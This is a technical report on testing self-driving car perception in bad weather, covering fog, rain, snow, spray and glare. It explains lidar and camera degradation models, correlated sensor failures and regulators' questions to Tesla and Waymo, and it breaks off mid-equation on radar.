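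d = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f),

where d is in metres, s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and about 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

Suppose a car detects stop signs at 80 metres in clear air, 55 metres in light fog, 35 metres in moderate fog and 20 metres in dense fog. On a dry road, it passes the first three tests and fails the last. Engineers who recorded only passes and failures would not see the failure coming, but those who also recorded detection distance would see the safety margin shrink. On a wet road, where the car needs more distance to stop, it already fails in moderate fog. A developer who tested fog only on a dry road and rain only in clear air could therefore put the failure threshold in the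 wrong place. The NIST experiment by Vassilev and colleagues has a related weakness because it uses the dry-road stopping distance even in heavy rain. Some of the wet scenes that passed might have failed with a longer stopping distance.

The detectors can also behave erratically. In one of the harshest scenes, with heavy rain, fog, a low sun and a tree partly covering the sign, the average confidence was 0.70 at the stopping distance. It rose above 0.75 at about 20 metres, fell again, and stayed above that level only from about 8 metres. An engineer who recorded only the first successful detection would have missed the drop, which could make a car release its brakes.

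It is uncertain how often production systems behave like this. Vassilev and colleagues compared their simulations with a few drives in a real vehicle and reported only qualitative agreement. In simpler scenes, thicker fog reduced one detector's confidence fairly consistently. When the decline is that regular, a few tests short of the limit might be enough to predict it. But developers cannot know in advance whether the decline will stay regular, so they have to take some measurements beyond the expected limit.

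NHTSA has asked Tesla to report the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with the fog density or visibility where Tesla knows it.

### Sensors that fail together

A second sensor adds less if it misses the same objects as the first. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss one object in a million.

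Now suppose that all the misses occur in fog, which is present 1 per cent of the time, and that objects appear equally often in all weather. To miss one object in 1,000 overall, each sensor must miss 10 per cent of objects in fog. The probability that both miss an object is the sum over weather conditions w:

P(both miss) = Σ P(w) × P(camera misses | w) × P(lidar misses | w).

Clear air adds no cases where both sensors miss an object, and fog adds 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming the sensors fail independently, although each sensor's own score is unchanged. The new figure still assumes that the sensors' misses are independent within fog. If the fog hides the same distant pedestrians from both, the rate could rise to one in 1,000, and the second sensor would prevent no misses.

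Testing the two sensors separately cannot show how often both miss the same object, and testing them together in clear air would produce no misses. In fog, both sensors miss the same object in one case out of 100, so a joint test with 300 objects has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such miss. This is a strong reason to test the full set of sensors together in the condition most likely to impair them all.

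If a radar missed only one object in 100 in fog, independently of the camera and lidar, all three sensors would again miss the same object only one time in a million. But this helps only if the car's software acts on a radar detection when the camera and lidar detect nothing.

Extra cameras help much less, because the same fog or dust lies in front of all of them. Low sun is a partial exception, since it may dazzle only the cameras that face it. NHTSA considers an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" relevant to the limits of camera-only perception, and has asked Tesla for all the material behind it. Tesla began removing radar from its driving system in mid-2021.

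### Whether extreme tests crowd out common risks

Test time is limited, and a team that spends it on dense fog may neglect ordinary traffic. The Waymo recalls give this objection some support, because the cars mishandled lane closures and construction zones, which are everyday features of freeways. Extreme-weather tests would not have revealed these failures. Changes that help in rare conditions can cause harm in common ones. A car that brakes whenever its view is slightly poor will brake needlessly in light haze. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility.

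The risk from a condition depends on how often the car meets it, how often the car then fails, and how serious the failures are. Suppose a car passes a cyclist once a mile and fails in one pass out of 100 million. Suppose it also meets a rare condition once per million miles and fails in 1 per cent of those encounters. Each situation leads to one failure per 100 million miles, so if the failures are equally serious, the two risks deserve equal priority.

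To bound each failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, engineers must stage about 300 encounters with the rare condition but 300 million passes of a cyclist. Staged tests are therefore practical for the rare condition, while passes of a cyclist are better tested by driving on the road, where a fleet encounters cyclists all the time at no extra cost. A developer can do both, but it needs to repeat its ordinary tests after each change it makes for an extreme condition.

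The same arithmetic limits how far into the extremes a developer should test. A condition that occurs once per ten billion miles adds only a hundredth as much risk as either example, even if the car fails every time.

### Knowing when it cannot see

A car designed to stay out of dense fog, or to stop when fog appears, may still need to perceive well in it, because avoidance can fail. Avoidance works best when a forecast or a map identifies the danger in advance. After the flood, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads that might flood. But even advance warning doesn't guarantee success. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, and that three days later, three of them drove into lanes closed off by cones.

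Glare at the end of a tunnel or a cloud of dust can impair a car's sensors with little warning. The car has to recognise the problem using those same sensors, which is hard because an image with no visible vehicles can mean either that the road is empty or that the vehicles on it are hidden.

Tesla gave its cars a degradation detection system when it began to remove radar. On 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash in NHTSA's investigation, the company started work on an update to that system. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. That does not mean it would have prevented them, and it apparently would not have changed the other six. Tesla has also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had it, and in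 July the agency asked for the test results. Even if the technique works as Tesla describes, it would not help with fog or dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

Detection also has to come early enough for the driver to respond. NHTSA asks Tesla to break down the time into three intervals: from when the obscured stretch comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert until FSD disengages. If recognition takes two seconds and the driver's response takes two more, a car travelling at 30 metres per second, a typical freeway speed, covers 120 metres before anyone brakes.

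A more sensitive detector would recognise fog sooner but also raise more false alarms. Suppose fog is present 1 per cent of the time, and the detector raises an alarm in 95 per cent of foggy moments and 5 per cent of clear ones. Only about one alarm in six would then be correct, because clear moments are far more common. Drivers may learn to ignore such alarms, and a robotaxi that stopped for each of them would be useless. In 2024 Tesla changed its alert for degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why and whether the company tested how the change affected drivers.

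A car can also look for indirect signs that it is not seeing well. If a detailed map places a large building 80 metres ahead and the camera can't find it, the air is probably not clear. If the radar reports a vehicle where the camera reports nothing, one of them is wrong. Another check is to run several detectors on the same image and treat disagreement as a warning. In most of the difficult scenes that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the five detectors disagreed widely. But in one scene, in clear daylight, the researchers had altered the colour, contrast and texture of the stop sign. As the car approached, the detectors' average confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15, and they agreed more closely as it fell. A monitor that relied on disagreement would have given its weakest warning when all five were losing the sign. The five had trained on the same photographs, which may have given them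 a shared weakness, much as fog impairs both a camera and a lidar.

Even after a timely warning, a driverless car still has to respond safely. If it stops in a freeway lane in dense fog, another vehicle may hit it from behind, so it has to perceive well enough to reach the hard shoulder or an exit. A developer that excludes dense fog from the ODD therefore still has to test the car in it, to check that it notices the fog in time and can get off the road safely.

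## Modelling lidar in fog, rain and snow

Fog, rain and snow impair a lidar in two ways. The particles weaken the laser light on its way to a target and back. They also reflect some of it straight to the sensor, which can produce a point where there is no object. Researchers can calculate both effects reasonably well for a single beam in uniform fog, but doing so is much harder for a car following a lorry on a wet road with water on its lidar's cover.

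### The lidar equation

Suppose a lidar sends out a pulse of energy E that lasts for a time τ, so that its power P₀ is about E/τ. The whole pulse lands on a matt surface at a distance R. The surface reflects a fraction ρ of the light (its reflectivity) and scatters it in all directions. The share that heads back towards the sensor, per unit of solid angle, is cos θ/π, where θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface. As seen from the target, a receiving lens of diameter d covers a solid angle of πd²/(4R²). Multiplying these terms gives the power that reaches the lens in clear air:

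P_clear = P₀ · ρ · cos θ · d² / (4R²).

Fog removes the same proportion of the remaining light in every metre. If α is the extinction coefficient, which measures this loss per metre, a fraction exp(−αR) of the light reaches the target and exp(−2αR) survives the round trip. The full equation, which Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues (2023), in *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect*, use in much the same form, is

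P = (E/τ) · ρ · cos θ · d² / (4R²) · T · exp(−2αR),

where T is the fraction of the returning light that the lidar's own optics pass on to its detector.

Visibility, V, is roughly the distance over which fog removes 95 per cent of the light in a beam. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, the extinction coefficient, α, is about 3/V. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, α is 0.06 per metre. Light reflected from a target 50 metres away travels 100 metres through the fog, so the signal is exp(−6), or about 0.25 per cent, of its clear-air strength. If visibility is 200 metres, the same target returns exp(−1.5), or about 22 per cent, so a fourfold increase in visibility makes the signal about 90 times as strong.

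A lidar reports a point only if the echo exceeds a minimum power, which keeps out noise. Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, estimate this minimum from the maximum range on the manufacturer's datasheet. Suppose that a lidar can just detect a surface with a reflectivity of 90 per cent at 120 metres in clear air. A surface at any other distance is then detectable if ρ · exp(−2αR)/R² is at least 0.9/120², which gives these maximum ranges for surfaces that face the sensor:

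| Surface | Clear air | Visibility 200 m | Visibility 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright (reflects 90%) | 120 m | 54 m | 26 m |
| Dark (reflects 10%) | 40 m | 27 m | 16 m |

At 50 metres in clear air, the bright surface returns nearly six times the minimum power. The lighter fog reduces the return to 22 per cent of its clear-air power, which is just above the minimum. The denser fog reduces it to about 1.4 per cent of the minimum, so the point disappears. A car in fog may lose the points on its dark paint first and keep a few from its number plate and lamps, which makes it harder for a detector to recognise.

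### Echoes from the droplets

The droplets' own echo follows a similar equation. Let β be the backscatter coefficient, the share of the light that each metre of fog sends back towards the sensor. The power returned from fog at distance r is proportional to β · exp(−2αr)/r², so the nearest fog would return by far the most light, but many lidars have their transmitter and receiver side by side, and the receiver's field of view does not fully cover the beam for the first metre or two. The false echo therefore usually peaks a few metres from the car.

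The strength of the fog's echo hardly depends on what lies beyond the fog, whereas the target's echo fades quickly with distance. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo may therefore show a nearby wall correctly but replace a distant car with a point in mid-air. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis et al., 2021) shows this pattern in a real recording. There were few false points on the side of the road where a hill returned strong echoes, but many on the other side, which was open beyond a guard rail. The lidar could also report the last echo of each pulse, which contained less noise, but fog still caused many false points.

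### Adding fog to a clear recording

Hahner and colleagues use these equations to add fog to recordings made in clear weather. Each recorded point has a distance R₀ and an intensity i, which the method treats as proportional to the received power. For every point, the program takes four steps:

1. It multiplies i by exp(−2αR₀) to find the weakened echo from the target.
2. It works back from i to the power of the pulse, using one reflectivity value for all targets.
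3. It calculates the fog's echo at every 10 centimetres between the sensor and the target, allowing for the length of the pulse, and finds the peak.
4. If this peak is stronger than the target's echo, it moves the point to the distance of the peak. Otherwise the point stays where it is, with a lower intensity.

The program also multiplies the distance of each false point by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, because the false points would otherwise form a perfect circle around the car.

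The published procedure has two gaps that make the simulated fog too mild, and they matter more for testing than for training. It moves points but never deletes them, so a faint echo that a real lidar would miss can remain in the data. It also cannot add a false point to a beam that returned nothing in clear weather, because there is no point to move, even though beams that meet no solid object are the most likely to return an echo from fog.

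The researchers tested the method on *Seeing Through Fog*, a set of real bad-weather recordings. They trained five detectors on 3,469 clear scenes, with and without simulated fog, and tested them on 786 scenes in real dense fog. Training with simulated fog raised all five detectors' average precision for cars, by 1.0 to 4.6 points. PV-RCNN, the best detector without simulated fog, improved from 46.0 to 47.4, compared with 77 in clear weather. Its score for pedestrians fell from 41.9 to 40.7. In light fog, three detectors improved on cars and two got slightly worse.

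These modest gains don't show whether the simulated fog was accurate. Even accurate fog might have produced only small gains, since no training can restore points that the lidar never recorded. Training on simulated fog can also make a detector more robust even if that fog doesn't make it fail in the same places as real fog would.

Haider and colleagues tested a simulation more directly by placing a plate with 3 per cent reflectivity 15.3 metres from a lidar in a fog chamber and comparing the measured points with simulated ones. The simulated share of points still detected in the fog differed from the measured share by 7.5 per cent on average, but the rate of false points differed by 48.2 per cent. Some of the mismatch may come from uneven fog in the chamber, whose distribution the team had not measured. Still, the result suggests that missed detections are easier to simulate than false ones.

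### Sampling snowflakes and raindrops

Fog droplets are so small and numerous that a model can treat them as a continuous medium. A snowflake or a large raindrop can block a noticeable part of a laser beam on its own, so models of snow and rain usually place at least some particles individually.

*LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner et al., 2022) models snowflakes as opaque spheres. For each scan line, the simulation scatters flakes at random over a flat plane, with numbers and sizes that depend on the snowfall rate. It then calculates how much of each beam each flake blocks, allowing for flakes behind other flakes, and the rest of the beam reaches the target. The simulation adds up the echoes from the flakes and the target, which can overlap if they are less than about three metres apart, and records the highest peak in the combined signal as the lidar point.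 Beams that miss every flake keep their full signal.

Because the model works in a flat plane, it exaggerates the effect of an individual flake. The modelled beam is about 30 millimetres wide at a distance of 10 metres, so a 5-millimetre flake blocks a sixth of it. In three dimensions, the same flake would cover only about one thirty-sixth of a round beam.

Snowfall often wets the road too, and the film of water reflects part of the beam forwards, away from the sensor. A separate step calculates how much this weakens the road's echo for water 0.1 to 1.2 millimetres deep. It then deletes points whose echoes fall below the lidar's noise floor, which the researchers estimate from the intensity of echoes from the dry road.

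They tested seven detectors on 1,404 real scenes in heavy snow. Training with simulated snow and wet roads raised average precision for cars in all seven, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. PV-RCNN improved from 39.7 to 41.8, compared with 45.4 in clear weather. These scores are lower than in the fog tests partly because the researchers required a closer overlap between detected and real cars. Adding wet roads to the simulated snow helped three detectors and harmed four, compared with simulating snow alone. Training PV-RCNN with simulated fog instead reduced its score in heavy snow to 38.2, so training for one kind of bad weather doesn't necessarily help in another.

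LISA, the rain model by Kilic and colleagues, starts from a rain rate and a standard distribution of drop sizes, in which small drops far outnumber large ones. From these it calculates the average extinction coefficient with Mie theory, which gives the exact scattering of light by a sphere. It then places drops wider than 50 micrometres at random in each beam and compares the strongest echo from a drop with the echo from the target. If both fall below the detection threshold, the lidar loses the point. If the drop's echo is stronger, the point moves to the drop. Otherwise the point stays near its original position, with a lower intensity and a random distance error that grows as the signal weakens.

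Rain weakens the beam much less than fog does. Kilic and colleagues compare their calculation with an established formula, which gives the loss as 1.45R^0.64 decibels per kilometre, where R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. In heavy rain of 30 millimetres an hour, the formula gives an α of about 0.003 per metre, so a target at 50 metres keeps about 75 per cent of its signal, compared with 22 per cent in fog with 200 metres of visibility. Much of the harm from heavy rain may therefore come from drops close to the sensor and from water on surfaces.

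Kilic and colleagues retrained three detectors with rain simulated by LISA and tested them on real rainy scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. Mean average precision rose by 2.3 to 5.7 points. However, a competing rain model raised PV-RCNN's score by 4.5 points, more than LISA's 2.8, and lowered another detector's by 14. An improvement in one detector is therefore weak evidence that a weather model is accurate. LISA's rain also reduced the scores of detectors trained on clear-weather data by more than the real rain did. The researchers acknowledge that a rigorous comparison would require recordings of the same scene in clear weather and in natural rain, with every object in the same place, and that no such public dataset existed.

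The three methods differ in what they leave to chance and what they simplify:

| | Fog method | Snow method | LISA rain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random element | Distance of each false point | Size and position of each flake | Size and position of larger drops, distance error |
| Density of weather | Uniform | Uniform on average | Uniform on average |
| Particles | A continuous medium | Opaque spheres | Spheres |
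| Pulse | Smooth, of known length | Smooth, of known length | Infinitely short |
| Wet surfaces | None | Road only | None |
| Lost points | None | On wet road only | Yes |

Because LISA's pulse is short, several drops close together cannot add up to one strong echo. The distribution of drop sizes also matters. When Haider and colleagues simulated a rain facility, their error in signal loss was 16.2 per cent using the drop sizes measured there and 31.6 per cent using the standard distribution. But the facility's rain was artificial. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* that such rain can differ from its nominal intensity and vary across the test area. The standard distribution might do better in natural rain.

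### Physical and learned models since 2025

Much of the recent work extends these methods. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, point out that there is still no established standard for simulating fog on lidar. Their software, Clear2Fog, reuses the method of Hahner and colleagues for lidar and adds a matching camera model, with a single visibility setting for both. This is useful for testing sensor fusion, which requires the same fog for both sensors. However, in their main experiments, they trained detectors on camera images, so the results provide little evidence about the lidar simulation.

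*DenoiseCP-Net* (2025), a paper on cars that share their lidar data, uses a more detailed rain model. The model divides each beam into several rays, so a drop can block some of them while others pass. The paper uses simulated weather for its evaluation because there was no real bad-weather dataset for this kind of shared perception, so its results depend on the weather model being right.

Learned models replace some or all of the equations with patterns from recorded data. *Adverse Weather Conditions Augmentation of LiDAR Scenes with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) turns a clear scan into an image of distances and compresses it. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, then produces a bad-weather version, and a final step refines the result using the original scan. Such a model can reproduce effects that nobody has written an equation for. But Mohamed and Huang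 warn that learned methods often make large errors in distance and intensity, or need a lot of training data from the target setting. It may also be hard to request fog with exactly 80 metres of visibility, and engineers need that control to find the point at which a detector fails.

Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine the two approaches. They use LISA's physics to add false points and remove those that would be lost in bad weather, and a neural network to adjust the intensity of the points that remain. The network learns from real recordings in snow and rain, with a penalty for departing too far from a physical formula.

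They then trained PV-RCNN on different mixtures of data and tested it on cars in real snow:

| Training data | Average precision |
|---|---|
| 4,000 simulated frames, intensity from physics alone | 4.1 |
| 4,000 simulated frames, learned intensity | 6.0 |
| 2,000 real snowy frames | 29.6 |
| 2,000 real frames and 2,000 simulated, physics alone | 30.4 |
| 2,000 real frames and 2,000 simulated, learned intensity | 37.7 |
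| 4,000 real snowy frames | 45.2 |

The learned intensities were clearly useful alongside real data, but not as a replacement for it. The simulated streets and cars also differed from the real ones, so the simulated snow alone does not explain the very low scores in the first two rows. The evidence for rain is weaker because the researchers could not find a large, labelled set of rainy recordings and tested the detector on simulated rain instead.

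### Spray, patchy fog and wet surfaces

Most of these models leave out the spray that other vehicles throw up from wet roads. This is a serious omission, because spray is common. Walz, Bijelic and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*, estimate that roads in Europe and North America are wet enough for spray about 100 times a year, while dense fog occurs about 12 times. They fitted a car with water nozzles and drove it in front of a car with two lidars. The cloud of false points behind the spraying car was 13.5 metres long at 60 km/h and 22 metres at 100 km/h. At some distances, the detector reported a phantom object in the cloud in every frame. Lorries can do more harm. In an earlier trial that Walz and colleagues cite, spray from a lorry at 60 km/h weakened lidar signals by up to 20 decibels, a factor of 100 in power.

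A system can therefore pass a simulated test without spray but fail in real spray, because the test never includes a phantom object behind the vehicle ahead or a vehicle hidden by the spray. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) includes spray and calculates the amount from the vehicle's speed and the depth of water on the road. However, it gives every drop a diameter of 1 millimetre. For a given amount of water, halving the diameter of the drops doubles the total area they present to the beam. Real spray becomes finer as tyres turn faster, so the model may let too much light through at motorway speeds. Researchers can compare such models with *SemanticSpray++* (2024), a set of labelled lidar, camera and radar recordings from a wet airstrip. But the vehicles ahead were a small car and a van, so researchers cannot use it to check how well a model simulates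 spray from lorries.

Uniform fog is also a simplification. Suppose half of a lidar's beams pass through fog with 50 metres of visibility and the other half through clear air. Objects 50 metres away return 0.25 per cent of their clear-air signal in the first half and all of it in the second. Uniform fog with the same average density would leave about 5 per cent everywhere. A test in uniform fog might underestimate how well the car sees on average, yet fail to reveal that it could miss a pedestrian behind the densest patch. Uniform fog also keeps the car's detection range constant, so a car that has slowed to a safe speed never meets thicker fog.

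Li and colleagues partly address this with a fog model for CARLA that divides the air into small cubes and adds up the loss in each cube along the beam, so the fog's density can vary. The model also takes each target's reflectivity from the virtual scene, whereas the method for clear recordings uses one value for everything. Someone still has to decide how the fog is distributed. Mohamed and Huang report that, for camera images, several groups use Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that looks plausible but may not match any real fog bank.

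Water on the sensor's cover can matter more than water in the air. If a film of water lets through half of the light in each direction, the lidar receives a quarter of its normal signal, which halves its maximum range in clear air. In tests with stationary cars 10 metres apart, Walz and colleagues found that fine spray reduced the points from one lidar from 2,015 to 128, and its detector's average precision from 100 to 18. Coarse spray left 1,001 points and an average precision of 91, possibly because heavier drops ran off the cover. The second lidar spins its whole housing, which throws water off. Its point count rose from 4,993 to 5,480 because the spray added false echoes, so the count would have been a misleading measure of how well it worked.

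Simulating a lidar cover that is always clean can again lead to false confidence, especially if the lidar has no wiper or washer. It also leaves out how long the problem can last, since a cover may stay wet after the car has left the spray. Ice could be worse because it does not run off, and none of the models above includes it.

A wet road can also add mirror images of cars to a lidar scan. A beam bounces off the water, hits a car and returns by the same path, and the lidar places the car along the beam's original direction, below the road surface. The model by Li and colleagues ignores everything after the first solid surface, and the wet-road step of Hahner and colleagues only weakens or removes road points, so neither can produce these mirror images. A simulation that leaves out wet roads also gives the self-driving car more road points than it would really have, which could make it seem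 better at finding the edge of the road. Anand and colleagues report that metal poles and traffic signs also return weaker echoes in rain, whereas LISA treats every object as dry.

The last gap is that manufacturers often do not disclose how their lidars turn returning light into points. Hahner and colleagues assumed a pulse width of 20 nanoseconds for the lidar in *Seeing Through Fog* in their fog study, but 10 nanoseconds for the same lidar in their snow study. That lidar also adjusts its gain in an unknown way so that its intensities always cover the full 0 to 255 range. The fog method imitates this by stretching the simulated intensities to the same range.

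Haider and colleagues had the advantage of a team member from Blickfeld, the lidar's manufacturer. They modelled the light detector, the electronics and the software that picks out echoes. They point out that light scattered back by fog can raise the background noise and hide a dark object close to the sensor, rather than create a false point. A model that only chooses the strongest echo may therefore produce more false points and miss fewer real objects than the lidar itself would.

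The direction of the resulting bias depends on the lidar. If its software discards echoes from fog, a simulation that keeps them may cause a false alarm that would not occur in reality. If the software raises its detection threshold in fog, a simulation with a fixed threshold may show objects that the real lidar would miss. Without the manufacturer's help, testers must measure the same lidar in real or artificial fog to find out which applies, and may have to repeat the measurements after a software update.

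## Modelling degraded cameras and radars

Each sensor needs its own model of the same weather. Fog weakens a lidar's echo, reduces contrast in a camera image, and seems to harm a radar mainly by leaving water on surfaces. Glare affects cameras but not radars, while radars pick up interference from other cars' radars.

### From the scene to the pixel

Light from an object passes through the air and the lens, which focuses most of it on the sensor and scatters a little. During the exposure, each pixel collects photons through a colour filter and converts them into an electric charge. The sensor turns the charge into a number and adds noise. Image processing then fills in the missing colours, reduces the noise and compresses the range of brightness.

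A simulator should add each disturbance at the step where it arises in the real sensor, because later steps alter it. For example, a program that adds night noise to a finished picture leaves out the effect of the camera's noise reduction, which might have erased a distant pedestrian along with the noise.

Physics-based fog simulations for cameras build on Koschmieder's law:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = exp(−αd).

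I is the colour the camera records, and J is the object's colour in clear air. The object's distance is d, and α is the same extinction coefficient as in the lidar equation. The fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera is t. A is the airlight, which is daylight that the fog scatters towards the camera.

Suppose visibility is 100 metres, so that α is 0.03 per metre. A pedestrian 50 metres away wears a dark coat with a brightness of 20, in front of a surface with a brightness of 60, and the airlight has a brightness of 90. About 22 per cent of the light from the coat and the surface gets through, giving them observed brightnesses of 74 and 83. The coat looks brighter than in clear air but is much harder to see, because the difference between it and the background has shrunk from 40 to 9. At 100 metres the difference would be 2.

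The equation needs the distance of every pixel and the colour of the airlight. A virtual scene supplies the distances, but a program has to estimate them for a recorded image. Mohamed and Huang found that earlier methods, which filled in distances between lidar points, often left distant regions completely free of fog because the lidar couldn't reach them. Poor estimates of the airlight also gave some simulated fog a blue or green tint. Their method estimates distance with a neural network and limits the airlight to colours close to those in more than 2,000 real foggy images.

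In 440 comparisons, people preferred the new images to those from an established method 93 per cent of the time. But when Mohamed and Huang used standard settings to train detectors on the simulated fog and then on real fog, the simulated images hurt performance overall. With ten times the standard learning rate, mean average precision was up to 1.2 points higher than with real fog alone. Simulated fog can evidently look convincing to people and still differ from real fog in ways that affect detectors.

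The equation also applies to amounts of light, whereas ordinary image files store brightness on a curve that suits the eye. In *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026), researchers photographed a display through artificial fog but did not calculate the fog's extinction coefficient from the pictures, because they had not calibrated the display, the camera's response, the exposure or the brightness of the fog.

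At night a single airlight colour is a poor approximation, because every headlamp and streetlight creates its own glow. More complete methods calculate how fog scatters light in each direction, but these methods need a lot of memory and computing time, according to Mohamed and Huang.

### Falling rain and drops on the lens

A falling raindrop appears as a streak because it moves during the exposure. A 2-millimetre drop falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so a 10-millisecond exposure records a streak 65 millimetres long. *Learning from Rendering* (2025) simulates the drops' sizes, speeds and positions, including the effect of wind. It removes drops that are out of view or behind objects, lights the rest with the lamps in the scene, and blends the streaks over the image.

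A raindrop on the lens or the glass in front of it stays in view much longer than a falling drop and acts as a small lens. *Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal* (2026) traces rays from the camera through each drop to the scene behind. The refracted rays produce a distorted miniature of the scene, often with a dark band around the edge. The method then blurs the drops, because a camera focused on the road cannot also focus on nearby glass. It puts 50 to 70 drops on each street image, but treats the scene as a flat picture at one distance. Because it works on single images, the drops do not run, merge or dry.

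Measurements suggest that drops on a camera's window can blur its images more than rain in the air does. For two years, the UK's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office observed fixed targets with cameras, lidars and radars at an outdoor site, as described in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026). On one October day in 2022, a downpour of more than 100 millimetres an hour made the camera's images less sharp. Later that day, it rained for several hours at less than 7 millimetres an hour. The images stayed sharp for the first half hour. Drops then formed on the camera's window, and the images were at times less sharp than during the downpour.

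This result comes from one camera on one day, but it probably understates the problem because the researchers left out images in which drops hid the target. In a simulator that adds only rain streaks, a car could cope with light rain that would blur its real camera.

*Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) adds wet surfaces as well as falling rain. Its evaluation uses surveys and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images using features from a neural network. A low FID means that the sets are similar overall, but not that puddles reflect headlamps at the right brightness, and that brightness determines whether a detector mistakes a reflection for a vehicle.

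### Bright lights and dark roads

Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, simulate night driving from the light in the scene to the final image. They estimate that at 60 frames a second, a typical pixel collects only a few dozen photons from the darker parts of a road. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that receives N on average varies by about √N. If the road gives 36 photons and a pedestrian's coat gives 30, the difference of 6 is about the same size as the random variation, so a single pixel cannot reliably tell them apart. A longer exposure collects more photons, but it blurs moving objects and causes bright lights to saturate more pixels, filling them to their limit.

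Headlamps can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas beside them. Some of their light scatters off dust, scratches and the edge of the lens opening, or reflects between pieces of glass inside the lens, and lands elsewhere in the image as flare. Suppose a headlamp is 100,000 times as bright as a nearby cyclist, and flare spreads one ten-thousandth of the lamp's brightness over the cyclist. The flare then adds ten times the cyclist's own brightness. An ordinary picture with 256 levels might record the cyclist as 1 and the lamp as 255, so a program that calculated flare from those numbers would add only 0.03 to the cyclist instead of 10.

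Ordinary graphics engines are poor substitutes for a camera. They produce pictures for people to view on a screen, so they compress the range of brightness and often lighten night scenes. Many calculate a wider range internally, but even those values may not correspond to real amounts of light. Graphics engines also describe colour with three numbers, although two street lamps that look the same to a person can emit different wavelengths and affect a camera's filters differently. Some engines represent headlamps as points, which light up the road but have no visible surface to dazzle the camera.

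Liu and colleagues instead calculate the light at many wavelengths. They render each of their 2,000 scenes four times, once each with light from the sky, headlamps, streetlights and other lamps. Because light from separate sources adds up, they can create dusk or night by adding the four versions with different weights. They model the lens with a point spread function, which describes how it spreads the light from a single point. They calculate this function from the lens's optical imperfections, the shape of its opening and a pattern of dust and scratches, then apply it to the whole scene. The model leaves out reflections inside the lens.

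They compared the result with night photographs from a Google Pixel 4a phone, taken at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. The simulated flare and saturation covered areas similar in size to those in the photographs. In both sets of images, a rider near a headlamp became easier to see as the exposure grew, until flare hid part of the rider at the longest exposure. However, they compared the images by eye, and the real and simulated scenes were different.

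A phone camera is also a poor substitute for a car's camera. Some automotive sensors have two light detectors in each pixel, one 100 times less sensitive than the other. When Liu and colleagues simulated such a sensor, flare saturated the sensitive detector, but the other still recorded a motorcyclist beside the headlamp. A test with a conventional sensor model could therefore show a failure that the car's own sensor would avoid.

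*SOLAS* (2025) adds the blur of an imperfect lens to simulated fisheye images. Its calculations closely matched those of Ansys Zemax OpticStudio, a standard lens-design program, but the comparison used a simple two-part lens and a field of view of 2 degrees either side of the centre. It also does not show how a particular lens behaves after several years on a car.

Simulated motion and exposure effects also need testing against real photographs. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) compares simulated and real images for noise, aperture and motion blur, at exposures of 30 to 130 milliseconds. These exposures are long for a moving car; Liu and colleagues assume about 16 milliseconds at night.

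Their scenes are static, so they also cannot show how long automatic exposure takes to adjust when a car leaves a tunnel. To simulate that, an engineer has to use the brightness of each frame to set the exposure of the next, with the same delay as the real camera. Exposure control can also cause errors outside tunnels. At the British test site, the camera began to overexpose the white parts of its target as fog cleared after sunrise.

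### Flickering lamps and dirty lenses

Many LED lamps switch on and off too quickly for people to notice. Suppose a traffic light is lit for 3 milliseconds of every 10. In bright daylight, a camera with a 1-millisecond exposure has a 60 per cent chance of catching only the dark part of the cycle, which makes the lamp look off. A simulator that keeps its lamps constantly lit will never produce this failure. To reproduce it, a simulator can give each lamp its own timing and add up the lamp's light over the exposure. Many sensors expose the image row by row, so for these the calculation has to use a different start time for each row.

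A program can easily produce a rough imitation of dirt by choosing a pattern of spots, blurring it because the dirt is out of focus, and mixing the dirt's colour into the image. But a fixed pattern doesn't reproduce how a dirty lens scatters light from a low sun. The dust in Liu and colleagues' lens model scatters light, so the model is a better basis for simulating a hazy film, although it would not represent a thick patch of mud. Engineers can check either model by photographing the same scene through a clean cover and a dirty one, with lamps at several angles.

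### Why a radar echo is hard to predict

Kung, Harisha and colleagues (2025), in *RadarSplat*, give the standard radar equation for the power of an echo as

P = P₀ · G² · λ² · σ / ((4π)³ · R⁴ · L),

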